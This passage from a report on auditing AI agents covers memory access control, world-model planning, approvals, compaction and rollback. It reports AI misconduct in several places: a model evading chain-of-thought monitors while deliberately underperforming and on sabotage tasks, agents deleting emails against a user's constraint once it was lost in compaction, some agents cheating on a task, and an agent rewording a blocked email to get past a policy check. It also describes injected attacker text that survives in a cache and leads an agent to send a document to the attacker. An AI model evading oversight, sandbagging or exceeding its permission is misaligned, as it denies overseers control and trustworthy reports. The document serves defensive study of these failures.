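The gain comes mostly from the factual questions. The relevance filter had no effect on these, since a preference that distorts an answer is usually relevant to the question. When Liu and Ding made each method admit the same number of entries, picking the most relevant entries led to failures on 44.3% of factual questions, picking at random led to failures on 31.7%, and the split-entry design led to failures on 23.3%. On their other benchmark, the same comparison showed no significant advantage for their design.

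Under both designs, the rules made the model ignore more of the preferences it should have applied. Before the test, Liu and Ding had set a target of at least 10 percentage points of total improvement, with no task losing more than 3 points of accuracy. The split-entry design improved the total by 8.8 points and lost 6 points of accuracy on personalisation, so it missed both targets. The rules also did little to reduce failures on remembered claims that contradict evidence. As long as the memories stayed in the context, none of the headings or labels the researchers tried brought the failure rate below 82%. No human checked the judging model on these four tasks, although its verdicts on the other benchmark agreed fairly well with people's.

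The design that judges whole entries drops doubtful factual claims but keeps doubtful constraints as supporting context. If consolidation has removed the source of the supplier's note, this design could well keep it, because "orders under 10,000 euros need no second quotation" reads like a constraint.

### Access limited by lineage

Some entries are safe for one agent to read but not for another, and their text may not show this. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) describes a finance agent that combines customers' incomes with their purchases and stores a list of 12,400 high-value customers, without their incomes. A marketing agent that is not allowed to read incomes later asks the shared memory for high-value customers and receives the list, which it could not have computed itself.

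In one system, each stored result carries its lineage, which lists the tables, columns and filters used to produce it. The memory program returns a result only if the requesting department has permission to read every sensitive column in that lineage. This check takes microseconds. The program checks the newest result first and works backwards. If none passes, the agent computes a new answer from the data it is allowed to read and stores it.

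In simulations with two sets of tables, a shared memory without this check leaked results in 18.8% and 25.5% of cases. With the check, there were no leaks, which follows from the design as long as the lineage is complete. But the share of requests that the memory could answer fell from 95.8% to about 82%, and the agents had to recompute the rest.

The guarantee weakens when lineage is incomplete. When the program recorded only half of the columns, leaks returned to 16.3% in one simulation and 10.3% in the other, and they disappeared only once it recorded 75% and 90%. Sangaraju and Vissa therefore extract lineage automatically from the database queries rather than trusting the agent to report it. A trial with a real agent leaked nothing, but it covered only nine requests. If a query reads a view (a saved query that behaves like a table), the extractor may record only the view's name and miss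 a sensitive column behind it. The system treats a result as fully sensitive when extraction fails, which Sangaraju and Vissa argue makes it fail safely. This safeguard would not catch the missing column, because the extractor can record a view's name without failing.

This rule protects confidential information, and the supplier's email contains none. Authority labels are needed to limit what the supplier's note can justify.

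### What a retrieval leaves for an auditor

Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to record hashes of the recalled memories and any admission decisions each time it assembles the context. Together with a saved copy of the text, these records show what the model received. Explaining why it received that text also requires the query and its filters, the candidate memories and their scores, and the version of the index that the program searched.

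The candidates matter because the cause of a mistake may be an entry the agent failed to retrieve. If the company's rule about two quotations was in memory but ranked eleventh, the auditor can learn this only from a list that includes the entries that weren't chosen. Admission and access rules also hide evidence. Sangaraju and Vissa's program records that it blocked something but deliberately never logs the blocked value. Logging an identifier would let an authorised auditor look up the entry without exposing its content to everyone who reads the log.

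Some products already produce some of these data. Weaviate's database returns each memory with an identifier, its dates and a score, and Mem0 has an option that shows why an entry ranked where it did. The harness has to save this output when the search runs, because if an auditor repeats the search weeks later, the store will have new entries, and the last-retrieved times and usefulness records will have changed.

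The index can change even when the entries don't. A developer may switch to another embedding model, which alters every similarity score. By default, Brady's system rebuilds its index at each start from the last thirty days of records, so a restart can drop an older entry from searches even though it stays on file. The auditor of the 8,400-euro order would need to know which index the agent searched that day, because the supplier's note was six weeks old by then.

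If the log is complete and shows that the note came first, the auditor knows that the model's input included the supplier's claim when the model placed the order. Wang and colleagues would record this as a candidate link, meaning that the note may have contributed to the order. Testing whether the order depended on the note requires running the decision again without it.

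## How an agent plans by predicting outcomes

The agent uses retrieved entries to choose an action, and it cannot undo some actions, such as sending an order. In scenario modelling, the agent predicts the results of several possible actions before it carries one out. The component that makes these predictions, called the world model, can be the language model that runs the rest of the agent or a separate model with its own weights.

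### One prediction per option

WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent, is an early and simple example. Gu, Zhang and colleagues built it (*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, 2024) because many actions on real websites cannot be undone, so an agent cannot try out each one before choosing.

On every page, WebDreamer has a model propose several actions, then uses another model call to drop those not worth exploring. On a shopping page, the remaining options might be clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. GPT-4o, acting as the world model, then writes a short description of what each action would change. Another call to GPT-4o scores each predicted result as 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages each action's scores over several predictions and carries out the action with the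 highest average, here clicking "Electronics" at 0.8. It then looks at the real page and starts again, so a wrong prediction affects only that step.

Predicting outcomes before acting raised an agent's success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on live websites, compared with an agent that acted without predicting. On a second set of live tasks, the rate rose from 20.2% to 25.0%. Predicting two or three steps ahead worked less well than predicting one, because the model planned actions that were not available on the pages it had predicted. The model tested is long out of date, but later agents have kept the same cycle of predicting and then acting.

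### When a small error reverses the choice

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to run out of paper and has two options. It can order at once from the supplier that has already quoted 8,400 euros, or it can ask another supplier for a quotation first. If the second quotation arrives in time, the company expects to save 300 euros. If it arrives late, the company has to pay 700 euros for an emergency delivery. Taking the immediate order as zero, and writing *p* for the probability that the quotation arrives in time, the expected value of asking is

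300*p* − 700(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p* − 700

Asking is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 70%.

| | Chance that the quotation arrives in time | Expected value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's prediction | 65% | −50 euros | Order at once |
| The true chance | 75% | +50 euros | Ask first |

An error of ten percentage points reverses the choice. The agent could easily make an error that large by relying on an old note about how slowly the other supplier replies.

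The calculation also leaves out the company's rule. If the agent had applied the two-quotation rule before scoring its options, it would have removed the option of ordering immediately, and the forecast would not have mattered. In this version of the story, the agent places the order because the supplier's false claim about small orders makes it look permitted and the forecast makes it look cheaper. An auditor who corrected only the forecast would leave the more serious fault in place.

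### Searching several steps ahead

Some actions bring a benefit only after several more, and tree search is a way to explore such sequences. Each situation is a node in the tree, and each action leads to a new node. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) used one language model both to propose the actions and to predict the situation each would lead to. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which had already succeeded in the game of Go.

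*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each round of the search into four phases. The program follows the tree down to a promising end point, adds possible next steps there, plays one of them forward to a result, and uses that result to update the estimated value of every node along the path. To decide which node to follow, it needs a selection rule. The version in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) is

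UCT(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *w* × √(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*))

Here *V*(*s*) is the estimated value of situation *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited it, *N*(*p*) is the number of visits to its parent *p*, the situation before it, and *w* sets how much the search favours options it has rarely tried. Suppose *w* is 1 and the search has visited the parent twelve times. One option has an estimated value of 0.6 after ten visits, and the other has 0.4 after two. The first scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10 and the second 0.4 + 1.11 = 1.51, so the search tries the second option next, despite its lower estimated value, because it has had fewer visits.

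A variant called PUCT also multiplies the exploration term by the probability that the language model gives to an action, so the search spends little effort on low-probability actions. An action with a poor final score may be a bad choice, or the search may have barely explored it. An auditor can tell which only from the visit counts.

Uncertain outcomes cause a different problem. *PlanU* (2025) points out that the usual language-model versions of this search sample the world model several times for an action's outcome and keep only the most frequent answer. In the purchasing example, the agent estimates a 65% chance that the quotation will arrive in time, so the search would keep "arrives in time" and ignore the other 35%. It would then value asking for the second quotation at +300 euros instead of −50. The agent would ask, which is the right action, but it would be relying on a wrong estimate.

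A program can also search by carrying out actions and then undoing them. In a sandbox of copied websites, Gu and colleagues found that an agent doing this solved 26.2% of tasks, compared with about 23% for WebDreamer and 17.6% for an agent that used neither method. It took 12 to 16 minutes per task, while WebDreamer took three or four. The researchers could also reset the copied sites after each attempt, but nobody can reset a real shop after it has accepted an order.

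### World models trained for the purpose

Developers can also train a separate model to make the predictions. Gu and colleagues had a program click and type at random on web pages, and another model described what changed each time. They trained a small model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million of these examples. In WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B completed 35% and 24% of the tasks in the two live sets, nearly as many as the much larger GPT-4o.

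Newer models cover a wider range of environments. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models that predict the responses of seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites, Android phones and search engines. The team trained them on more than ten million recorded interactions and graded their predictions against the real environments' responses. On the team's own benchmark, they predict better than other leading models. Much of their use is in training other agents, as substitutes for real environments.

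What such a model predicts depends on the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between predicting the whole next state and predicting only what changes. The first suits command lines and text games, where the output is short, and the second suits web pages, where a click may alter a few elements out of thousands. The survey cites accuracy of about 99% for single steps in two simple text environments. At that rate, a fifty-step prediction made without correction would be right throughout only about 61% of the time, if errors were independent. Most agents therefore look at most a few steps ahead and then check the real state.

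A separate world model gives auditors another component to track, because it can change while the main model stays the same. Some developers instead train the agent itself to look ahead. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes an agent that weighs and discards options internally before it acts, so the harness has no separate predictions to save.

### How much the predictions help

Recent results are mostly disappointing. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of simulating an action before taking it. In the tasks that involved acting, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most models did worse on average with the simulator, except those in the GPT-5 family. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions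 they received.

In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of a planning agent accounts for its success. Their agent operates a desktop computer. A model proposes three actions, then acts as a judge and picks one. The researchers varied the information they gave the judge. In one condition they gave it the real future screens, which they obtained by saving the state of a virtual machine, carrying out each action, recording the result and restoring the machine. They also tested the agent with and without a written tutorial for the task. The table gives success rates for one of their models, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 360 tasks with up to 50 steps each.

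| What the judge saw | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| A text prediction, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| The real screens, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

The tutorial added ten points, while perfect foresight added about three without the tutorial and almost nothing with it. The text predictions made the agent with a tutorial worse, partly because they described things that would not have happened. The researchers had another model sort 2,116 failed runs that had used real future screens. The most common fault was that the agent could not tell whether it had finished the task, and it often stopped too early even when shown the true result. Nguyen and colleagues tested models from only one family and did not train the judge, so a stronger judge might make better use of the same screens.

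Their results conflict with one from Gu and colleagues, who lost most of WebDreamer's improvement when they removed its predictions and had the model score the actions alone. The quality of the scorer may explain the difference. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank actions directly, without predicting any screens. It raised success on a set of Android tasks by 5.8 to 16.4 points and beat agents that used a world model. They also found that the same predictions for the same actions could help more or less depending on how the program presented them to the scorer. *WebWorld* (2026) likewise found only small gains from prediction at run time and concluded that world models are more valuable for producing training data.

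These benchmarks count finished tasks, but not how often a prediction stops an agent from doing something harmful and irreversible. Preventing such actions was the original reason for predicting. There is good evidence that today's agents finish few extra tasks by looking ahead, but almost none on whether looking ahead makes them safer. In an audit, finding a prediction in the log does not prove that it affected the agent's choice.

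### Keeping the options that the agent rejected

An ordinary log records the actions an agent took, but not the outcomes it predicted for the actions it rejected. An agent that considers three actions at each of 50 steps makes at least 150 predictions and carries out 50 actions. If the log contains only those 50 actions, nobody can later tell whether the agent overlooked a better option or considered it and scored it too low.

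Shah and Kathrotia propose that when a harness evaluates an action before carrying it out, it should log the candidate action, the predicted outcome and the policy decision. To explain a choice between several actions, it has to keep rather more:

- every option the model proposed, including any that a filter removed before scoring, with the reason for the removal;
- each prediction in its original wording, with its probability if it had one, and the text that the scorer saw;
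- each score, the number of visits in a tree search, and the rule that turned the scores into a choice;
- the exact versions of the models that proposed, predicted and scored, with their instructions and settings.

In the purchasing example, the first item matters most. A record showing that "order at once" passed the policy check because "small orders are exempt" would lead the auditor straight to the supplier's note.

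The harness also has to label predictions. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, the agent's history held simulated and real results side by side. If a program later consolidated such a history into memory without the labels, it could store "the other supplier replied too late" as a fact about a supplier that the agent never contacted.

### Checking forecasts against results

Once the harness has stored a forecast with a probability, an auditor can compare it with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

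Suppose the purchasing agent put the chance of on-time delivery for its last five orders at 90%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and every order except the fourth came on time. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.142. Forecasting 80% every time would have averaged 0.16, so the agent did slightly better, though five forecasts are too few to prove much.

The Brier score is also not very sensitive to the kind of error that reversed the choice above. If the true chance is 75%, forecasts of 75% will average 0.1875 in the long run, and forecasts of 65% will average 0.1975. It would take about 300 similar forecasts for the difference to reach twice its standard error. An agent can therefore have a respectable score and still regularly get close decisions wrong.

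Many predictions don't come with a probability. WebDreamer averages ratings of "complete", "on track" and "incorrect", so its score of 0.8 for an action doesn't mean that the action has an 80% chance of succeeding. For predictions in plain text, an auditor can grade how closely the description matches the real result, as the Qwen Team did, but the result may not show everything the action changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer but may produce no informative output.

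The larger gap concerns the options the agent did not take. The purchasing agent ordered at once, so nobody can find out when the second quotation would have arrived or check the 65% forecast that decided the matter. An agent that is too pessimistic about second quotations will rarely ask for one, so it will rarely see evidence that it is wrong. *Seer* (2026), which adds prediction to small research agents, carries out only the selected actions and adds only their real results to the history. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) feeds real results back to its world model, but only for a few of the proposals the model rated highest. Any record built this way over-represents options that looked good in advance.

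A developer who can copy the environment, as Nguyen and colleagues did, can have the agent try every option and score all the forecasts. A company cannot copy its suppliers, but it could have the agent take its second choice in a small random share of cases, provided that both options are allowed and the stakes are low. This gives up some expected benefit each time but produces evidence about options the agent normally avoids.

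### Whether the written plan is the real reason

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. For the 8,400-euro order it might read: "Paper will run out on Friday. A second quotation will probably come too late, and small orders don't need one. I'll order now." Like any text a model generates, this apparent explanation of why the agent acted may be wrong.

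*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor, human or automated, can detect what it is looking for more accurately than a simple baseline. The paper tests both properties with openly available models.

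In their first study, the researchers had models analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They found a pattern in one model's internal activity associated with stating that a flaw existed, and suppressed it. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated step contributed to the answer. They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. Although the jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, it matched the human grades for that model in only 42% of cases. Calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across the three models tested, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human graders agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them.

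The second study used factual questions with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor reading the reasoning correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning added nothing measurable. Seven methods of examining the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact cause. The first study is more worrying for auditors because companies will be tempted to have one model review another's logs.

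Evidence about the leading commercial models is patchy. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI test and report in different ways. One outside group has evaluated 18 frontier models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that faithfulness depends on where and how a cue reaches the model, so a result for hints in a user's question may not hold for a note retrieved from memory.

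OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, is the most recent disclosure from a developer. It reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could evade the monitors while deliberately underperforming in evaluations, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change "a substantial decrease".

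OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But to the extent that those flags depend on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might extend the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

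There is still a good case for keeping the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI monitors every use of Astra with tools by outside customers for misalignment, which it says takes significant computing power, while also calling for audit methods that go beyond the chain of thought. The reasoning can be useful to an auditor even if it isn't a faithful account of how the agent decided. The agent wrote it before the order went out, so an auditor can check its forecasts whether or not they influenced the choice. An auditor can also trace its claims. For example, searching the agent's memory for "Small orders don't need one" would turn up the supplier's note. If the reasoning never mentioned the exemption, that would be only weak evidence that the note had played no part.

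An auditor may not have the agent's original reasoning on file. Li and colleagues note that a provider may release a summary instead, which can leave out hesitations and changes of mind or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The harness should record whether it received the original or a summary.

The model's written reasons matter less when ordinary code makes the final choice, as in WebDreamer. An auditor can then see from the saved scores exactly why the code chose one action over another, although why the model gave those scores remains uncertain. When a model makes the choice, as in the agent that Nguyen and colleagues tested, its written reasons are often the only account of that choice, and the auditor can treat them as a hypothesis to test.

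## The loop that turns plans into actions

A chosen action has no effect until the harness carries it out. Before it runs a tool call, such as a request to order paper for 8,400 euros, the harness may check the call or ask a person to approve it. It also retries failed calls, shortens the context when it fills up, passes work to other agents and tries to undo attempts that went wrong. According to Nian and colleagues, current logs rarely show retries, approvals or handoffs between agents as separate steps.

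### Checking a call before it runs

A harness can check whether the agent may use a tool, and it can check the arguments of each call. The purchasing agent needs its ordering tool, so a check on the tool alone would let every order through. Only a check on the amount and the quotations on file could stop an order with a single quotation. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks that all controlled access to tools but did not check the arguments by default.

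Many developers write such rules into an instruction file, which the harness pastes into the working context. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of these files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. The model may well follow a rule without a matching control, but no code stops it from breaking the rule.

Logs can easily omit calls that a check has blocked. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether it was routine or a second attempt to get around the policy. The log may also show that the agent queried a database but omit the query and its results.

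Automatic auditing is also unreliable when logs omit approvals. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a program checked sequences of actions in existing agent logs against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program's general-purpose rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

### Holding outside effects until the end

Checking calls one at a time misses harm that several reasonable calls cause together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the team on duty. The agent needs to read the logs, and the team expects a message, but the message may disclose the key.

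The Cordon system treats the whole task as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. While the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent sees as if it were the real workspace. It holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. At the end, Cordon checks all of this together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the policy. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes to the real workspace and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

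The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. In one, a routine-looking helper command changed a file that controls remote access to the machine. In another, a clean-up command deleted many files, all inside a folder the agent was allowed to change. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Existing kinds of defence, as adapted by the researchers, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers built the workflows around the risks Cordon looks for, so this result is weak evidence of how much it would catch elsewhere.

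Staging works only for tools whose effects pass through the harness. Cordon blocks a tool that bypasses the harness, or records that the tool crossed the boundary. Some outside actions also cannot wait until the end of a task. For example, the purchasing agent will not receive a second quotation if its request stays in the outbox.

Once an action has left the outbox, the harness may be unable to undo it. It can restore a file from an earlier copy, but it cannot take back a delivered email. If a supplier has accepted an order, the company can ask to cancel it, but that is a new action that the supplier may refuse. Chen and colleagues call this kind of repair "compensation" and distinguish it from undoing. A crash between sending an action and recording it is especially hard to handle. Cordon resends the action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the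 case for someone to review.

Staging the 8,400-euro order would have given the company a last chance to count the quotations. It might not have exposed the supplier's false claim, because a Cordon transaction covers a single task and the agent had read the email six weeks earlier, in a different task. The company could have traced the order back only as far as the memory note, unless the note recorded its own source.

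### What a person approves

A person often makes the last check before an action. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex ask for permission before certain calls. Chen and colleagues object that these requests usually cover one call and omit its context, including the results that led to it and the other pending actions. Cordon limits each approval to one action, one destination and one time period, so approving one message does not authorise the next.

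Suppose the company had required a manager to approve every order above 5,000 euros. The manager's screen might show the supplier, the paper, the price and an "approve" button. These details would be accurate, and the manager could reasonably approve the order. But the screen would not show that the agent had only one quotation, or that it was treating small orders as exempt because a supplier had told it they were.

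There are good reasons to treat an approval click as a decision. A named person who could have refused saw a description of the action and allowed it. If clicks didn't count as decisions, approvers would have little reason to read the requests. But people can decide only about what they know, and the harness controls what they see. They may also have too little time. Sixty requests a day take half an hour at thirty seconds each, but opening the file and checking the quotations might take five minutes per request, or five hours in all. A company that sets aside half an hour has in effect chosen to let most requests through after a glance.

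The click is therefore good evidence only that the manager accepted what was on the screen. In this case, it would show that the manager accepted the price and the supplier, but not that they waived the second quotation. For the click to count as a waiver, the screen would have to state that the file held one quotation, that the rule required two, and that the agent was relying on an exemption from a supplier's email. The harness would also have to save what the screen showed, because a log entry reading "approved" does not record what the manager approved.

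It is hard to measure how well approvers do this job. Chen and colleagues ran their workflows under fixed policies of approving, rejecting or a mixture of the two, which does not test anyone's attention. Approval rates are not enough either, because a manager who approves 98% of requests may be careless, or 98% of the requests may be fine. A company could test a manager by mixing in requests with known faults and counting how many the manager catches, provided that the harness cannot carry out the faulty ones.

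### One approval, two orders

Even a careful approval can lead to more than the approver agreed to. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who approves one transfer of 500 dollars. The system issues a token, a code that permits one transfer, and the money goes out, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent asks again, and the system issues a new token. The user pays twice on one approval, even though each token worked only once, as intended.

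To see how often agents ask again, the researchers gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each action uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action a second time. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handoff to another agent. The researchers created the uncertainty on purpose, so these figures do not show how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use. Asking again can be sensible, since a payment without a confirmation may have failed. The fault was in the token system, which issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeat requests.

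The researchers' remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval outside the model's context. The record links the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may run. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, CapLease returns the existing record without granting another use. Just before the tool runs, CapLease marks the use as taken, in a single step that two copies of the agent cannot both complete. It then sends the action with an identifier that stays the same on every retry, so the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeats.

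CapLease prevented all duplicates in the tests. So did a simpler version that kept the same records on a central server, which suggests that the lasting count matters more than the design of the token. Both versions depend on the receiving service to ignore repeats, and duplicate effects came back when the researchers used a service that did not.

CapLease must also recognise when two differently worded calls would do the same thing. Matching rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. It also depends on correct tool descriptions. When the researchers wrongly labelled state-changing tools as read-only, CapLease allowed 97% of the unsafe test cases.

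The purchasing agent could fail in the same way if the supplier's website accepted an order and then timed out. An ordinary log would show two orders, each with a valid token, and an auditor might conclude that the manager had approved both. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs to know how many times the harness used each approval. Shah and Kathrotia would keep that count with the approvals in their separate control store.

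### What compaction leaves out

According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), most harnesses compact the working context when it is 90–95% full. The summary that replaces the history tends to preserve the goal and next steps but can omit instructions about how to do the work.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these instructions side constraints. Removing one leaves the task's goal unchanged but changes which actions are acceptable. After news reports of an agent that deleted emails without permission, the researchers tried to reproduce the failure. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the user sent a message such as "continue" that did not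 authorise deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the constraint in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those and in 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the constraint immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining failures may have come from the summary, since at least one summary changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam.

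Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long conversations and tested several ways of compacting the conversations. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. GPT-5.4 mini retained between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the conversations and the summary instructions. Constraints survived more often in shorter contexts and when the user had stated them recently. Marking a constraint as important also helped, but even with the method that benefited most, retention rose only from 24% to 38%.

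The 17% average is probably too pessimistic for real work with stronger models. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. That figure includes descriptions of the desired product, of which summaries lost only 6.2%. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. These instructions are closer to side constraints, so a fairer comparison is about 64% retained in real sessions and 17% in the artificial ones. Language models judged what survived in both studies, and a second judge in Salle and colleagues' study put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

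Losses also build up over repeated summaries. In another experiment, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, which the user gave only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each new summary started from an earlier one, so a lost rule rarely came back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints.

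Test scores would not have revealed the problem, because compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the quality of the work by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This was probably because the agents could reread their own files. The agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, so the experiment did not show that lost rules cause cheating.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store constraints separately. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a list, which the harness attaches to the summary. In their three test settings, the lists contained 90–95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that makes compaction delete a legitimate rule. Shah and Kathrotia propose protecting the list by building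 it from the user's own messages before the agent reads any untrusted text.

A simpler measure is to put standing rules in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that Salle and colleagues' harness places next to each new summary. This would work for the two-quotation rule, but not for an instruction that a manager gives halfway through a task.

A summary does not show what it left out. If the harness has discarded the earlier context, an auditor may see an agent break a rule without learning that the rule was no longer in the model's input. The harness therefore needs to keep the full text from before each compaction and record which version the model received at each later step.

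### Handing work to another agent

An agent can avoid some compaction by delegating part of a task to a sub-agent with its own working context. The sub-agent receives only what the main agent passes on, so a constraint can disappear, as it can in a summary. For example, the main agent might send the instruction "order paper from the usual supplier" and omit the rule about quotations.

Delegation can also hide who started an action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses an outside program to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but not the first agent's instruction or how the second agent chose the program.

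Permissions should shrink, or at least not grow, when an agent delegates a task. Shah and Kathrotia note that ordinary code can check that a sub-agent has no permissions that the main agent lacks. In CapLease, passing on an approval also uses up or reserves part of the main agent's allowance, so the two agents cannot both use the same approval.

### Undoing a failed attempt

When an attempt fails, the harness can return to an earlier point and try another approach. Besides deleting the failed steps from the transcript, it may need to undo file changes and remove new memory entries. The server that runs the model may also still hold calculations from those steps in its cache, which stores calculations for text the model has already processed.

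Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this trace can affect later decisions. Their agent had to send a sensitive document to the finance desk. It first explored a path where it read text naming a different, attacker-controlled recipient. The application then rejected that path and removed it from the transcript, but the server kept its cache. When the agent then sent the document, the request to the model contained none of the attacker's text.

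In 25 of 63 cases, the agent sent the document to the attacker. When the researchers repeated each case with the same new input but a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript, the agent never sent the document to the attacker. All 25 failures also disappeared when they replaced only the attacker's words in the cached text with the same number of neutral words, which rules out the length of the cache as the cause. In seven of the 25 cases, the attacker's text gave no order and only stated a recipient.

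Of the seven models, two failed in all nine of their cases, one in six, one in a single case and three in none. A warning in the prompt to distrust rejected material reduced failures on five of the models from 25 to 14 of 45 cases. The failure also occurred when the researchers undid the path with the rollback function of LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. That function correctly restored the transcript but does not guarantee the state of the server's cache.

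The risk is limited to applications that keep a session's cache after undoing part of the session. Many servers are not affected because they reuse cached calculations only for text that appears in the new request. Zhang and Yang list it as unknown whether the hidden caches of commercial providers are affected. The harness can fix the problem by rebuilding the session's cache, cutting it back to the point before the failed attempt or restoring a saved copy.

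This failure is unusually likely to mislead an auditor. The transcript and the request are both clean, and rerunning the model from the log builds a fresh cache, which in these experiments always produced the safe decision. The auditor would probably conclude that the agent could not have sent the document to the attacker, unless the harness had recorded which cache the model used.

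## How behaviour changes as the agent learns

An auditor who reruns an old decision may get a different result because the agent has changed since. Its owner usually wants it to change, because a purchasing agent that has learned which suppliers deliver late is more useful than one that hasn't. But the agent can learn to skip a check in the same way, without anyone deciding that it should. Drift is any change over time in how an agent behaves on the same kind of task, whether for better or worse.

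### Six layers that can change

| Layer | Who changes it | How fast | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or an agent that trains itself | Hours to months | A new file of weights, which a hash can identify |
| Persistent memory | The agent | After any message or task | The old wording, if the store keeps its history |
| Instructions and skills | Staff, the developer or the agent | Minutes | Earlier versions, if someone keeps the files under version control |
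| Tools | The developer, an outside service or the agent | Minutes for the agent's own tools, at any time for an outside service | Code for the agent's own tools, often nothing for an outside service |
| Harness | Its developer | Up to 18 releases a week in the coding harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured | A version number and release notes |
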